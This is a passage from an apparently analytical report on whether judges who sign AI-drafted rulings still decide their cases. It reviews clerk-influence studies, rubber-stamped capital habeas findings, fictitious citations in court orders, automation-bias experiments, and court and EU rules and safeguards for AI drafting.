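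The effect was modest overall. When a justice's clerks were one standard deviation more conservative, the share of conservative votes rose by about one percentage point. On average, a justice's most liberal and most conservative groups of clerks were 1.96 standard deviations apart, and justices voted conservatively 46.8 percent of the time. The difference between the two groups is therefore

1.96 × 0.010 ÷ 0.468 = 4 percent more conservative votes

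or about two extra votes in every hundred. The effect was much larger where the stakes were higher:

| Type of case | Extra conservative votes with a justice's most conservative clerks |
|---|---|
| All cases | 4% |
| Closely divided | 12% |
| High-profile | 17% |
| Legally significant | 22% |

*Estimates from Bonica and colleagues, compared with the same justice's most liberal clerks.*

Bonica and colleagues consider whether clerks influence justices because justices delegate decisions to them or because the clerks persuade the justices. Delegation should have the most effect in minor cases that bore the justice, but the researchers found the opposite. They therefore favor persuasion, though they call the evidence suggestive.

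This somewhat supports the defenders of AI drafts, because a justice who changes her mind after hearing an argument has still decided. But her vote also depended on whom she had hired a year earlier, which has nothing to do with the merits. Some justices apparently worried about their clerks' influence. Antonin Scalia often hired a liberal "counter-clerk," and Anthony Kennedy at times had conservative lawyers and judges screen his candidates.

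The study offers less evidence about drafts than about advice. Justices usually vote before anyone writes the opinion, so most of the clerks' influence probably came through memos and conversation. Bonica and colleagues checked whether clerks had more influence on justices who let them write first drafts. The estimate pointed that way, but it was about as large as its margin of uncertainty, so the result is inconclusive. The better parallel to a clerk's influence is an AI tool's influence on a judge who asks it to analyze the pleadings before she has made up her mind.

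Rehnquist's argument also relied on the gap in experience between justice and clerk, though clerks had some influence despite it. A judge may feel much less superior to a model whose output seems to draw on more case law than she knows, and so be easier to persuade.

### Findings written by the winning side

An American judge who tries a case without a jury has to state findings of fact and conclusions of law. Judges often ask the lawyers to propose them, and some sign the winner's version word for word. *Memorandum from Hall to Liebman*, in the archive of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, reports that most federal appeals courts had disapproved of doing this mechanically but had not treated it as a ground for reversal.

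The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). A woman claimed that a North Carolina city had refused her a management job because of her sex. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, the trial judge issued a short memorandum after a two-day trial, finding that the city had discriminated. He then asked for proposed findings to expand his own, considered the parties' submissions and issued the final version.

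In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticized judges who copy the winning party's findings, especially when those findings are assertions without citations to the record. But it held that even copied findings are the court's own, and that an appeals court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong. The Ninth Circuit cited *Anderson* in *Black v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1997) for the point that adopting a party's findings "verbatim" is not in itself a reversible error.

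*Anderson* settles who is legally responsible for the text, but not whether the judge thought about it. That second question was easy in *Anderson* because the judge had decided in writing before he asked for a draft. However, the rule also protects judges who sign a draft without having reached a conclusion of their own. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), the Supreme Court criticized verbatim adoption in circumstances that cast doubt on whether the judge had engaged with the facts.

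### Capital cases in Harris County

Death penalty cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, show how far judges can go in copying others' drafts. After a death sentence, a prisoner can file a habeas application raising problems that the trial record may not show, such as a defense lawyer who never looked for evidence of childhood abuse. Under a 1995 law, both sides propose findings, and the trial judge then makes his own written findings.

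Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018), in *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, compared the findings prosecutors proposed with those judges signed. In the 191 contested sets of findings for which both documents survived, prosecutors had proposed 21,275 separate findings and conclusions, and judges adopted 20,261 of them (95 percent) word for word.

| What the judge did | Sets of findings |
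|---|---|
| Signed the prosecutors' document without changing its heading | 167 |
| Adopted every finding after cosmetic changes, such as a new title | 16 |
| Recommended denying relief in original work | 2 |
| Recommended relief for the prisoner | 6 |
| Total | 191 |

*Counts from Steiker and colleagues.*

Of the 40 judges with complete records, 34 had adopted every finding that prosecutors ever proposed to them.

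A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that judges weren't reading, since most habeas claims fail and prosecutors may have described the facts correctly. But the pattern of changes doesn't look like editing. A judge who read critically and mostly agreed would reject a few findings in many cases, whereas all 1,014 proposals that judges declined to adopt were in the last eight sets, about 127 in each. One judge did cross out a phrase in two of 113 findings, which is better evidence of reading than any of the signatures.

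The dates are harder to explain. An average set had 111 findings, so a judge who spent two minutes on each would have needed almost four hours. Some judges signed on the day the prosecutors filed. One judge signed 13 days before the deadline for proposals, when the prisoner's lawyers had not yet sent theirs. Another signed a set six days before the prosecutors filed it. A third wrote on his copy, "I think I've previously signed this." In early 2017 a new judge signed 243 findings on the third day of his term, and his predecessor signed an identical copy two weeks later, after leaving the bench.

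These signatures strongly affected later review. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals gives trial judges "almost total deference" on historical facts, and a 2002 study found that it adopted their findings in 92 percent of the cases examined statewide. Federal courts then defer to the state courts. Judges had held a live hearing in only 25 confirmed instances, so for many prisoners the prosecutors' document may have been the only detailed account of the facts that any court adopted.

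Steiker and colleagues work on capital punishment at the University of Texas, and a clinic their group runs there collected the data. They read handwritten notes in the files as evidence of private contact between prosecutors and judges. That interpretation is open to argument, but the counts are much less so because anyone can compare the documents. Harris County is not the only example. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that Alabama courts adopted an 89-page order from the state attorney general's office one business day after receiving it, with the word "proposed" still in the title.

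Harris County is an extreme case to compare with AI drafts. The drafter was the losing party's opponent, and every judge knew it. A model has no stake in the outcome, so a judge who signs its drafts unread would probably do less harm. But the Harris County judges didn't read the text more critically, even though they had an obvious reason to distrust it and, in most cases, should have had a competing version from the defense. Steiker and colleagues list a lack of resources and the absence of consequences for signing among the causes, and either could arise in a busy court that uses AI drafts.

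### A dog, a blogger and two false citations

In a San Diego case, by contrast, the losing side drafted the order. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog that lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. A court commissioner heard both of them testify in September 2024, ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer's draft cited two cases for the idea that a court should consider the well-being and stability of the people involved. The commissioner approved the draft as matching her oral ruling.

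Neither case existed as cited. The citation for the first, *Marriage of Twigg*, belongs to an unrelated criminal case. The second had the name of a real spousal support decision but the wrong year and volume. Munoz's side had introduced both. She had found *Twigg* in a Reddit article about pet custody by a blogger called Sassafras Patterdale, and her lawyer, who was her cousin, also relied on it. The lawyer later conceded that some of her false information may have come from AI tools.

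The appeals court's opinion, *Campos v. Munoz*, appears in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* The court held that relying on fictional cases is an abuse of discretion. It accepted that the commissioner could have reached the same result from real law, but it objected to "the path the court took" because the false cases may have affected how much weight she gave to the parties' stability. But Torres's lawyer had written the order and never objected to it, so the court held that he had lost the right to complain. It affirmed the order in March 2026 and fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 for defending the cases on appeal.

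The commissioner apparently listened to both witnesses, decided, and only then asked for a text, as defenders of write-up drafts recommend. There is little doubt that the result was hers, but the reasons may not have been. Nobody recorded the hearing, so it is impossible to tell whether she mentioned *Twigg* herself or first saw it in the draft.

The case also shows that the losing party may not catch what the judge misses. Torres had good reason to attack the reasoning, yet his lawyer copied it into the order and did not point out that the cases were invented until the appeal, about a year later. By then the order had made them look more reliable. Munoz's lawyer told the appeals court that she had assumed the citations were already vetted because they were part of the court record. In his column *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at another California appeals court,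 describes this as a false citation gaining credibility with each legal document it passes through. People also check less carefully when they share a task, which Skitka and her colleagues gave as one reason for automation bias.

A second California case, the Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Rudy Contreras*, ended differently. A mother wanted a protective order for her son against his father, and the father's brief cited fictitious cases. The mother's lawyer found the error and told the judge before she ruled. According to Atkins (2026), in *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law*, the judge used the citations in her ruling anyway, and the appeals court reversed the ruling in May.

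Barmann (2026), a supervising judge, argues in *Don't sign blind* that since *Campos*, California judges share lawyers' duty to verify that the law they rely on is real. That duty is clearest for citations, but the appeals court also expected judges and lawyers to confirm that a real case supports the point the order cites it for. This takes longer and requires some thought about the reasoning.

### Writing as a test of the decision

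Some judges think that even careful checking can't replace writing. To write a ruling for a tenant, for example, a judge has to describe the landlord's best argument and answer it. If she can't answer it, she may realize that she has picked the wrong winner. American judges say that such an opinion "won't write." On this view, writing the draft is part of deciding, and a judge who only approves a draft skips a step that might have shown her that her decision was wrong.

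For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held three one-hour focus groups in 2025 with 12 British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court. One participant said that a critical part of writing the "clever bit" of a judgment is "to think through the result in a human way," and that an AI system working by prediction isn't doing that. Another said that nobody else would write any part of a judgment he or she handed down. That judge's assistant prepares chronologies and analyzes cases, but the judge goes back to the documents and cases when writing.

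The same groups included judges who wanted to delegate much of the writing. One complained that English judgments are too long because three-quarters of each consists of the facts, the statute and the arguments, and wanted AI to write those parts and leave the judge only the decision. Another was certain that AI could save 10 percent of the job by reading the paperwork and suggesting the right answer, which would delegate much more than the writing.

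The line between work a judge can delegate and work a judge must do seems to depend on the court. Appellate judges found it tedious to set out facts that another court had already established. For a judge who hears witnesses, the facts are the main part of the job, and the participant who sat in the county court wanted humans to keep handling them. Participants were more open to AI drafts in high-volume courts, where judges have less time to write. Many trial rulings depend mostly on facts, though, so a machine's account of the facts could do the most damage in the same courts where the practical case for AI drafts is strongest.

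The writing argument could also apply to reading. One judge pointed out that someone browsing the case papers comes across things that don't fit, and feared that judges who rely on AI would stop going to the source documents. Another thought AI might reduce confirmation bias because it "doesn't know what you think the answer is." But a judge who asks a model to write up her decision has to tell it the answer, so she loses this advantage.

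Twelve judges are too few to represent the profession, and they were describing their own experience of writing. They may also have other reasons to defend writing their own opinions. Participants said they enjoyed their own style, and one warned that nobody would take the pay cut to become a High Court judge if the work stopped being fun. Judges are also more likely to remember an opinion whose reasoning failed as they wrote it than the many they wrote easily and got wrong.

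Justices have sometimes changed their votes at the writing stage. Bonica and colleagues mention reports that Chief Justice John Roberts changed his vote in the 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act after the justices had assigned the opinion. They also describe *Sanders v. United States* (1963), in which Richard Posner, then a clerk to Justice William Brennan and later a well-known judge, apparently misunderstood his instructions and drafted an opinion for the side that the justices had voted against. Brennan and other justices found the draft convincing enough to change their votes.

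The *Sanders* story supports both sides. The justices changed their decision after reading a draft they had not written, so a judge can learn from someone else's text that she was wrong. But deciding first did not protect their conclusion from a persuasive draft, even though several experienced judges had reached it together. Whether the change was anchoring or good judgment depends on whether the new result was better.

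A clerk who can't make the argument work may tell the judge, who then benefits from the test of writing out the reasons without doing the writing herself. A model will usually write out weak reasons anyway, so the judge gets no such warning.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

If writing makes people think, the words a machine suggests may affect what they think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The researchers gave the others an assistant, based on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that they had set to suggest text favoring one side as people typed. Independent readers then rated the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own views.

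People who wrote with an assistant that favored social media wrote more favorable posts than those whose assistant opposed it, and they also expressed more favorable views in the survey afterward. The survey result matters more for judges, because a change in the posts alone could mean that people accepted convenient sentences they didn't believe.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended the work in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), with more than 2,500 participants in two experiments. Writers' views again moved toward those in the assistant's suggestions, and most writers didn't notice the bias. Warning people about it, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. Suggestions that appeared during writing influenced people more than similar arguments they read as fixed text.

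That last result complicates the judges' argument. Writing may be a good test when the words are a judge's own, but writing with a slanted assistant seems to influence the writer more than reading the assistant's views does. A judge who types her reasons while accepting suggested sentences may feel that she has done the thinking, and could be more influenced than a colleague who marks up a finished draft. Courts that ban complete AI drafts but allow AI writing assistance might be permitting the riskier practice.

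The conditions in these experiments were unlike those in a courtroom. The participants were members of the public writing briefly about matters of opinion, with little at stake. They had no case file, no opposing lawyers and no duty to give reasons that an appeals court could examine. Judges also start with firmer views on many legal questions than most people have about social media. And neither experiment compared people who composed a text with people who approved a complete one, which is the comparison needed to test the argument about writing. Researchers could give judges the same file, ask for a provisional result, and then have half of them write the reasons and half review an AI draft. If writing the reasons tests the provisional result, the writers should change their minds more often than the reviewers, mostly in cases where that result was wrong.

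### Judges who edit

Many good judges don't write their own opinions. Ward and Weiden described the work of a modern justice as largely "voting and editing." If a ruling counted as a judge's decision only when the judge wrote the opinion, many respected American rulings would not count. Those who hold that approving a draft can amount to deciding can therefore argue that it doesn't matter who or what wrote the sentences, as long as the judge could have reached another result.

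Whether approving a draft amounts to deciding depends largely on what it means to say that the judge could have rejected it. Every judge in Harris County had the legal power to reject a finding, and 34 of the 40 with complete records never used it. That power alone is too weak a test. A stricter test is whether the judge would have noticed and changed course if the draft had been wrong. Brennan meets it, since he changed his vote when he encountered a better argument. The judge who struck out a phrase in two findings probably meets it for those findings. A judge who signs a draft before the other side has filed does not meet it, even if everything in the draft is true.

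Under this stricter version, editing can still amount to deciding. A judge who knows the file, sees that the draft in the tenant's case leaves out the plumber and sends it back has decided the case as fully as if she had written the draft herself. This version also explains why writing helps, since writing forces a judge to go through the file and editing doesn't. Its weakness is that it depends on what the judge would have done with a different draft, which no one can tell from her signature.

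The reply also works better for results than for reasons. In *Campos*, the commissioner could have ruled either way and apparently ruled as she thought right, but the appeals court still found an error because her stated reasons had no basis. The loser learns from the reasons why he lost, and the next court reviews them. In a supreme court, they also become law that other judges have to follow. A trial judge gives up little by editing a draft on a routine motion under settled rules instead of writing it. A court making new law gives up more, because much of what it decides is which reasons to give, and the British justices who insist on writing their own judgments are protecting that choice.

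## Whether safeguards can keep the decision with the judge

A judge's signature doesn't show whether she would have caught a bad draft, so some courts and researchers focus on working conditions that make catching one more likely. They hold that whether a judge who reviews an AI draft is deciding the case depends on when the draft arrives, what it covers and how she checks it. A court can influence all three.

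The best argument for this view is that different procedures could have prevented each of the failures on record without banning borrowed text. Wingate's order went out because it skipped his chambers' usual review. Some Harris County judges signed before the other side had filed, and they faced no consequences. The San Diego commissioner decided the dog case before she asked for a draft, but she let a lawyer supply the legal authorities and apparently didn't look them up.

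In the tenant's case, the judge could write down $5,000 before she opens the draft. She could ask the software to write only the procedural history and the undisputed facts, and then check the landlord's filing to confirm that the ruling answers each of his points.

A safeguard can become a formality as easily as a review can. Courts need evidence that a safeguard changes what people do, but rule makers have mostly acted without such evidence.

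### What Quebec's courts allow

In August 2026 the heads of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed common guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. They advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, weigh evidence, assess credibility, decide the outcome or draft any part of the analysis in a ruling. Judges may consider using it to correct, reword or translate text they have already written, if the changes are purely linguistic.

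The guidelines also advise judges not to give an AI tool draft judgments or notes on a pending case, so a Quebec judge can have AI polish a speech but not her own ruling. This advice appears among the rules on confidentiality, and the four courts say they don't yet have a secure tool of their own, so they may relax the restriction once they have one.

Judges may also use AI for a "strictly descriptive" summary of a document or a witness's testimony, and they can base the descriptive part of a text on it after checking it against the source. The courts distinguish reporting what someone said, which AI can help with, from choosing what is relevant, which only the judge can do. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because every summary leaves something out. Rodriguez's tool omitted the 45-minute wait from its summary of the curbside voting testimony, so a judge who relied on it would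 have overlooked the wait without deciding whether it was relevant.

The guidelines name anchoring as a risk that judges should be able to recognize. An annex contains an eight-step self-assessment. In one step, the judge checks whether she formulated her own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its output as the starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier work. If not, the annex advises her to abstain. A judge who meets these conditions decides first and leaves a record that would let someone check this later. But the annex is optional and has no normative force, and the guidelines as a whole are recommendations.

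The courts had reasons for caution. In April 2026 Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court of Québec set aside an arbitrator's award because its reasoning relied on legal sources that didn't exist. He also gave guidance on using AI to draft awards and, by extension, judicial decisions, according to *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm BLG.

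The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial in which 22 volunteer judges used nine specialized tools between December 2025 and March 2026. The project team set the tools to refuse requests for draft judgments, legal opinions or help with a decision. More than half of the 893 sessions were with a writing assistant, which judges used mainly to revise and reword text. After two months, 13 of 17 judges reported moderate or significant time savings.

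This suggests that AI can be useful to judges even when it doesn't draft their rulings. The evidence is weak, though, because the judges volunteered, estimated their own savings and had no comparison group. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the participants took too much work. Nine of the 19 judges in the final survey said the output needed significant verification before they could use it.

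None of the judges in the pilot reported that AI had influenced a decision, but most people who wrote with a biased assistant in the co-writing experiments didn't notice the bias. When the project team tested the pilot's citation-formatting tool, the tool invented an author's first name in one of ten questions. The judges who rated it gave it 91 percent approval, and the Superior Court of Québec suggests that users may not notice such rare failures.

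Other courts set different limits on AI use. An advisory committee of New York's courts says a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, according to *From Process to Evidence*. Under New York's policy for judges and court staff, general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal writing and research. The Newfoundland and Labrador Court of Appeal does not approve of any use of generative AI by judges or clerks, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*. Only three of the courts in that survey had rules for clerks, who may well write the first draft. In 2025 the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, published guidelines for American judges by Rodriguez and five co-authors, which explicitly warn of automation bias.

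### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in binding law. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, providers (the companies or bodies that develop AI systems) must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output.

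Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one the Act names, so Article 14 does not mention anchoring, such as the pull of a $9,000 figure on a judge who reads the file carefully and distrusts the software. They point out that automation bias occurs where people use a system, yet the provider has the duty to enable awareness of it. The court that uses the system is a "deployer," which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Although a provider can put a warning on the screen, only the court can decide how many cases a judge must finish in a week.

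Article 14's aim of making overseers aware of automation bias is also modest, because the article does not require anyone to measure whether they catch errors. It prescribes a specific checking procedure only for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second reader for a draft judgment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when an overseer has recognized automation bias, which will make compliance difficult to test.

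Most drafting aids for judges fall under these duties. In *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the European Commission gives examples of how it classifies court software:

| Software | Commission's classification |
|---|---|
| Analyzes the facts and the law, then drafts a ruling or part of one | High-risk |
| Drafts small-claims decisions from case data and templates | High-risk |
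| Suggests text for a ruling based on similar past cases | High-risk |
| Improves the style of a ruling the judge wrote, without changing its content | Exempt |
| Compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions it doesn't address | Exempt, if it suggests no answers |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Outside the category |

Unlike Quebec's courts, the Commission treats polishing a draft judgment as low-risk. The difference makes sense because the Act is concerned with the system's effect on the decision, while Quebec's rule also protects confidentiality. The Commission's examples don't cover the practice that Rodriguez describes, in which a judge dictates the result and her reasons and the software only turns them into prose. Software used this way does more than edit style but less than analyze the facts and the law.

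A court can't avoid the high-risk category by promising that a judge will review every draft. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). These guidelines, which interpret the Act, came out in May as a draft, so details could change. The duties for court software do not apply until December 2, 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

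### Deciding first

Under Quebec's annex, a judge is supposed to form her own view before she consults the tool. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the recommendation or ask for it.

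Participants who faced these obstacles over-relied on the AI less than those who got the recommendation and explanation immediately, but they still followed some wrong advice. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a court that asked judges which version they preferred might choose the least effective one. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people who enjoy effortful thinking less are more likely to over-rely. Judges probably enjoy it more than most people, which is a small reason to expect cognitive forcing to work well for them.

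Meals are very different from rulings, and the participants were not experts. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is a closer test, in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for signs of disease in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. In one workflow they saw the AI's findings from the start, and in the other they first recorded a provisional answer. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it.

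Deciding first thus seems to make people more independent of the AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad. If the judge in the tenant's case records $5,000 and the draft then points to a month of broken heating that she overlooked, she may stick to her figure when she should raise it. Whether judges should decide first depends on how often the draft is right and how much a court values a judge's own view for its own sake.

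The radiologists took no longer when they had to answer first, which surprised the researchers. A judge who has already read the file and made up her mind would probably need only a few minutes to write down her conclusion. A judge who would otherwise have relied on the draft to decide would also have to do all the thinking she would have skipped, which is the purpose of the safeguard.

Deciding first doesn't remove anchoring entirely. The pathologists in the cell-counting experiment made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, and the AI's estimates still pulled some of them to the wrong side of the threshold. But a recorded first answer also lets a court measure how far a draft pulls the judge. In the tenant's case, no one could calculate the draft's weight of 0.75 without the judge's recorded $5,000. One case would prove little, since the draft might have given her a good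 reason to move. An auditor would have strong evidence of anchoring if judges moved as far toward unsound drafts as toward sound ones.

No one appears to have tested whether safeguards keep the decision with judges who review AI drafts. The closest evidence comes from Pakistan, where training seems to have made judges more likely to decide the outcome before using the chatbot.

### Explanations and linked quotations

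Unlike a risk score, an AI system that explains itself gives a judge reasons to examine, but this may not make it easier to oversee. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Their participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive and answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with its help than alone, but explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

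This finding is a concern for AI drafts because a draft is largely an explanation of the outcome it proposes. The experiment used LSAT questions, so it is closer to legal reasoning than most research on AI advice. But unlike judges, the participants had no case file or opposing briefs to check an explanation against.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found that explanations do help under some conditions. Across five studies, 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money a right answer earned. Over-reliance depended on these factors. People checked the AI's answer when an explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves, and otherwise tended to accept it.

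This supports linking each quotation in a draft to its place in the record. The judge can read the original sentence in seconds, whereas testing a paragraph of fluent reasoning takes almost as much effort as writing it. The law students in Los Angeles had such links and caught most of their assistant's mistakes. But every student with the assistant had links, so the trial didn't measure how much the links helped.

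A genuine quotation can also mislead. If the tenant testified that the heating "never worked properly" and then admitted under questioning that it had worked since March, a link to the first statement confirms only that she made it. A judge has to read the surrounding page to find the admission, and a tool that highlights the quoted words makes it easier to forget to do so.

Links don't help a judge find omissions, which *From Process to Evidence* argues a review of the output can't catch "even in principle." A court can partly solve this by having the judge list each point in the parties' filings and note where the ruling answers it. The landlord's defense would then appear in the list with no answer beside it.

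The Commission's exempt tool for finding unaddressed factual questions works this way. But if the same model wrote the draft and compiled the list, it could miss the same defense in both. The parties are a safer source for the list. A court could ask each side to submit its points on one page, which a landlord without a lawyer could manage more easily than a legal brief. None of the experiments described here tested this.

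### Two opposed drafts

A judge who reads only a draft for the tenant sees the strongest case for one result. She could instead ask the model for two drafts, one for each side. Psychologists have some evidence that considering opposing arguments weakens anchoring. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or low price to them. The price influenced their valuations less when the experimenter also asked them for arguments against it.

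Those experts came up with the arguments themselves, but language models can also argue both sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about a story they could not read. Two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers and could support their claims with quotations, which software checked against the text. People who followed the debate answered 88 percent correctly, compared with 60 percent for people without help. They also did better than people who heard from a single model arguing for an assigned answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

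The single model resembles an AI draft that favors the wrong side, so the comparison is encouraging. But the questions had correct answers, and the readers learned about the story only from the models. A judge already has the parties' briefs, which argue both sides, so a second draft adds less for her. It mainly lets her see whether a convincing ruling can be written for the opposite result.

For awards, the effect of a second draft is easy to estimate. Suppose the drafts propose $9,000 and $3,000, and the weight of 0.75 that the judge gave to one draft now divides equally between them:

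award = 0.375 × $9,000 + 0.375 × $3,000 + 0.25 × $5,000 = $5,750

With one draft she awarded $8,000, so the second draft cuts the pull on her award from $3,000 to $750. It would cut the pull by the same amount even if $9,000 had been the right award. Opposed drafts reduce the influence of any single draft, including a good one. In a case with only one reasonable outcome, they could also make the weak side look stronger than it is.

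The model needs only a minute or two to write the second draft, but the judge might need ten or fifteen minutes to read ten pages. Judges in Quebec could not use this safeguard under their guidelines, because both drafts would contain reasons.

### Accountability, warnings and training

Judges already sign their rulings and answer for them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a follow-up to their flight simulation study. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The effect seems to depend on what people are accountable for. A court that reviews how quickly its judges close cases gives them a reason to trust drafts.

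In a separate flight simulation, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling professional pilots they would have to account for their use of the automated systems made no difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Judges resemble the pilots more than the students, since they already work under professional duties. Another rule telling judges that they are responsible may therefore add little. Appointing conscientious judges and clerks might do more than any rule on AI.

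A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly special conditions. People must learn, before they form a view, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to go along with it. FaXin, the Chinese system that alerts supervisors when a judge departs from its recommendation, comes close to this, because the judge knows which result will bring questions. A court could instead select rulings for review at random, regardless of whether the judge agreed with the draft.

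Warnings are easy to add, but they did not protect people from the slanted assistant in the co-writing experiments. Specific training does somewhat better. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, another simulated-flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because a person who knows that the machine may be wrong can check its output, but she may still not notice what it missed.

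In the same experiment, crews of two were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong directives. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and this result is a reason not to expect too much from a second reader. However, his second clerk works independently, whereas the crew members shared a task and may have relied on each other. A court that adds a reader should probably have that person start from the file, not from the first reader's marked-up copy.

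### Planted errors and audits

As AI drafts improve, judges will see fewer errors, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, where volunteers looked for a target among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

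If reading works like visual search, a judge who catches 70 percent of errors when 6 percent of drafts are wrong will catch a smaller share when only 2 percent are wrong. Improving a court's software could then weaken its judges' review. Reading a ruling differs from scanning a picture, so the size of the effect may differ, but the radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions and then accepted wrong ones behaved similarly.

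Because real weapons are rare in luggage, airport security inserts fictional ones into X-ray images of real bags. A court could likewise insert errors into some drafts. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested a version of this while training people to manage a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Participants who experienced occasional failures of the adviser during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who didn't, though still not completely. The experiment was very small, with 24 participants. In later work, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterward.

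A court can also use planted errors to measure how well its judges review drafts, because it knows where the errors are. Suppose one draft in 20 contains a planted error, and a judge reviews 400 drafts a year. If she caught 14 of the 20 planted errors, her catch rate would be 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 20 points, which is too wide for the court to conclude much about her. With 50 such judges, there would be 1,000 planted errors and the margin for the whole court would shrink to about three points, so the method is better for evaluating a court's procedure than for grading a judge.

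A planted error could end up in a real ruling unless software reveals it before the judge signs, and a single failure of that step would harm a litigant and embarrass the court. Courts can avoid this by using closed cases, but judges would then know that it is an exercise. Judges who expect planted errors may also become too suspicious and reject sound text.

An audit of edits requires no deception. Software can store the AI draft beside the signed ruling so that a court can see which words the judge changed. Steiker and colleagues made a similar comparison by hand in Harris County, which was revealing because the pattern was so extreme. The number of edits is usually a poor measure of how carefully the judge reviewed the draft, because a judge can correct 50 commas without noticing that a defense is missing, or rightly change nothing in a good draft.

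Someone has to reread a sample of cases from the file to learn whether unchanged drafts were sound. If each of the three students who audited the 188 Los Angeles default judgments spent 14 minutes on every case, the audit took about 132 hours. The court spends about 2,000 hours a year reviewing such requests, so a yearly audit of that size would add less than 7 percent to that time. Contested cases would take far longer to audit, and the auditor would need a judge's experience.

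Audits also have to continue, because a new model makes different mistakes and a catch rate measured on an earlier version may not apply to the current one. When Microsoft changed the version of the underlying model, the Superior Court of Québec had to retest all its tools and postpone the pilot by several weeks.

Judicial independence limits who can run an audit. If a justice ministry or a supervisor could see how often each judge departs from the software's drafts, judges might do so less often. The court could report individual results only to the judge concerned and publish only totals.

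### Whether the safeguards use up the saving

Critics can object that a safeguard strong enough to keep the decision with the judge uses up the time the draft was meant to save. Quebec's courts partly concede this, warning judges that the need for control can cancel apparent gains in efficiency.

Suppose the judge in the tenant's case would normally spend 90 minutes reading the file, 20 deciding and 60 writing, or 170 minutes in all. If she reads and decides as before, but has AI write the ruling and spends ten minutes reviewing it, she needs 120 minutes and saves 50. The safeguards then reduce that saving.

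| Safeguard | Minutes added (invented example) | Closest trial with judges |
|---|---|---|
| Record the result, the amount and the main reasons before opening the draft | 5 | Training in Pakistan that seems to have encouraged deciding first |
| Open 20 linked passages | 10 | None; law students used links in Los Angeles |
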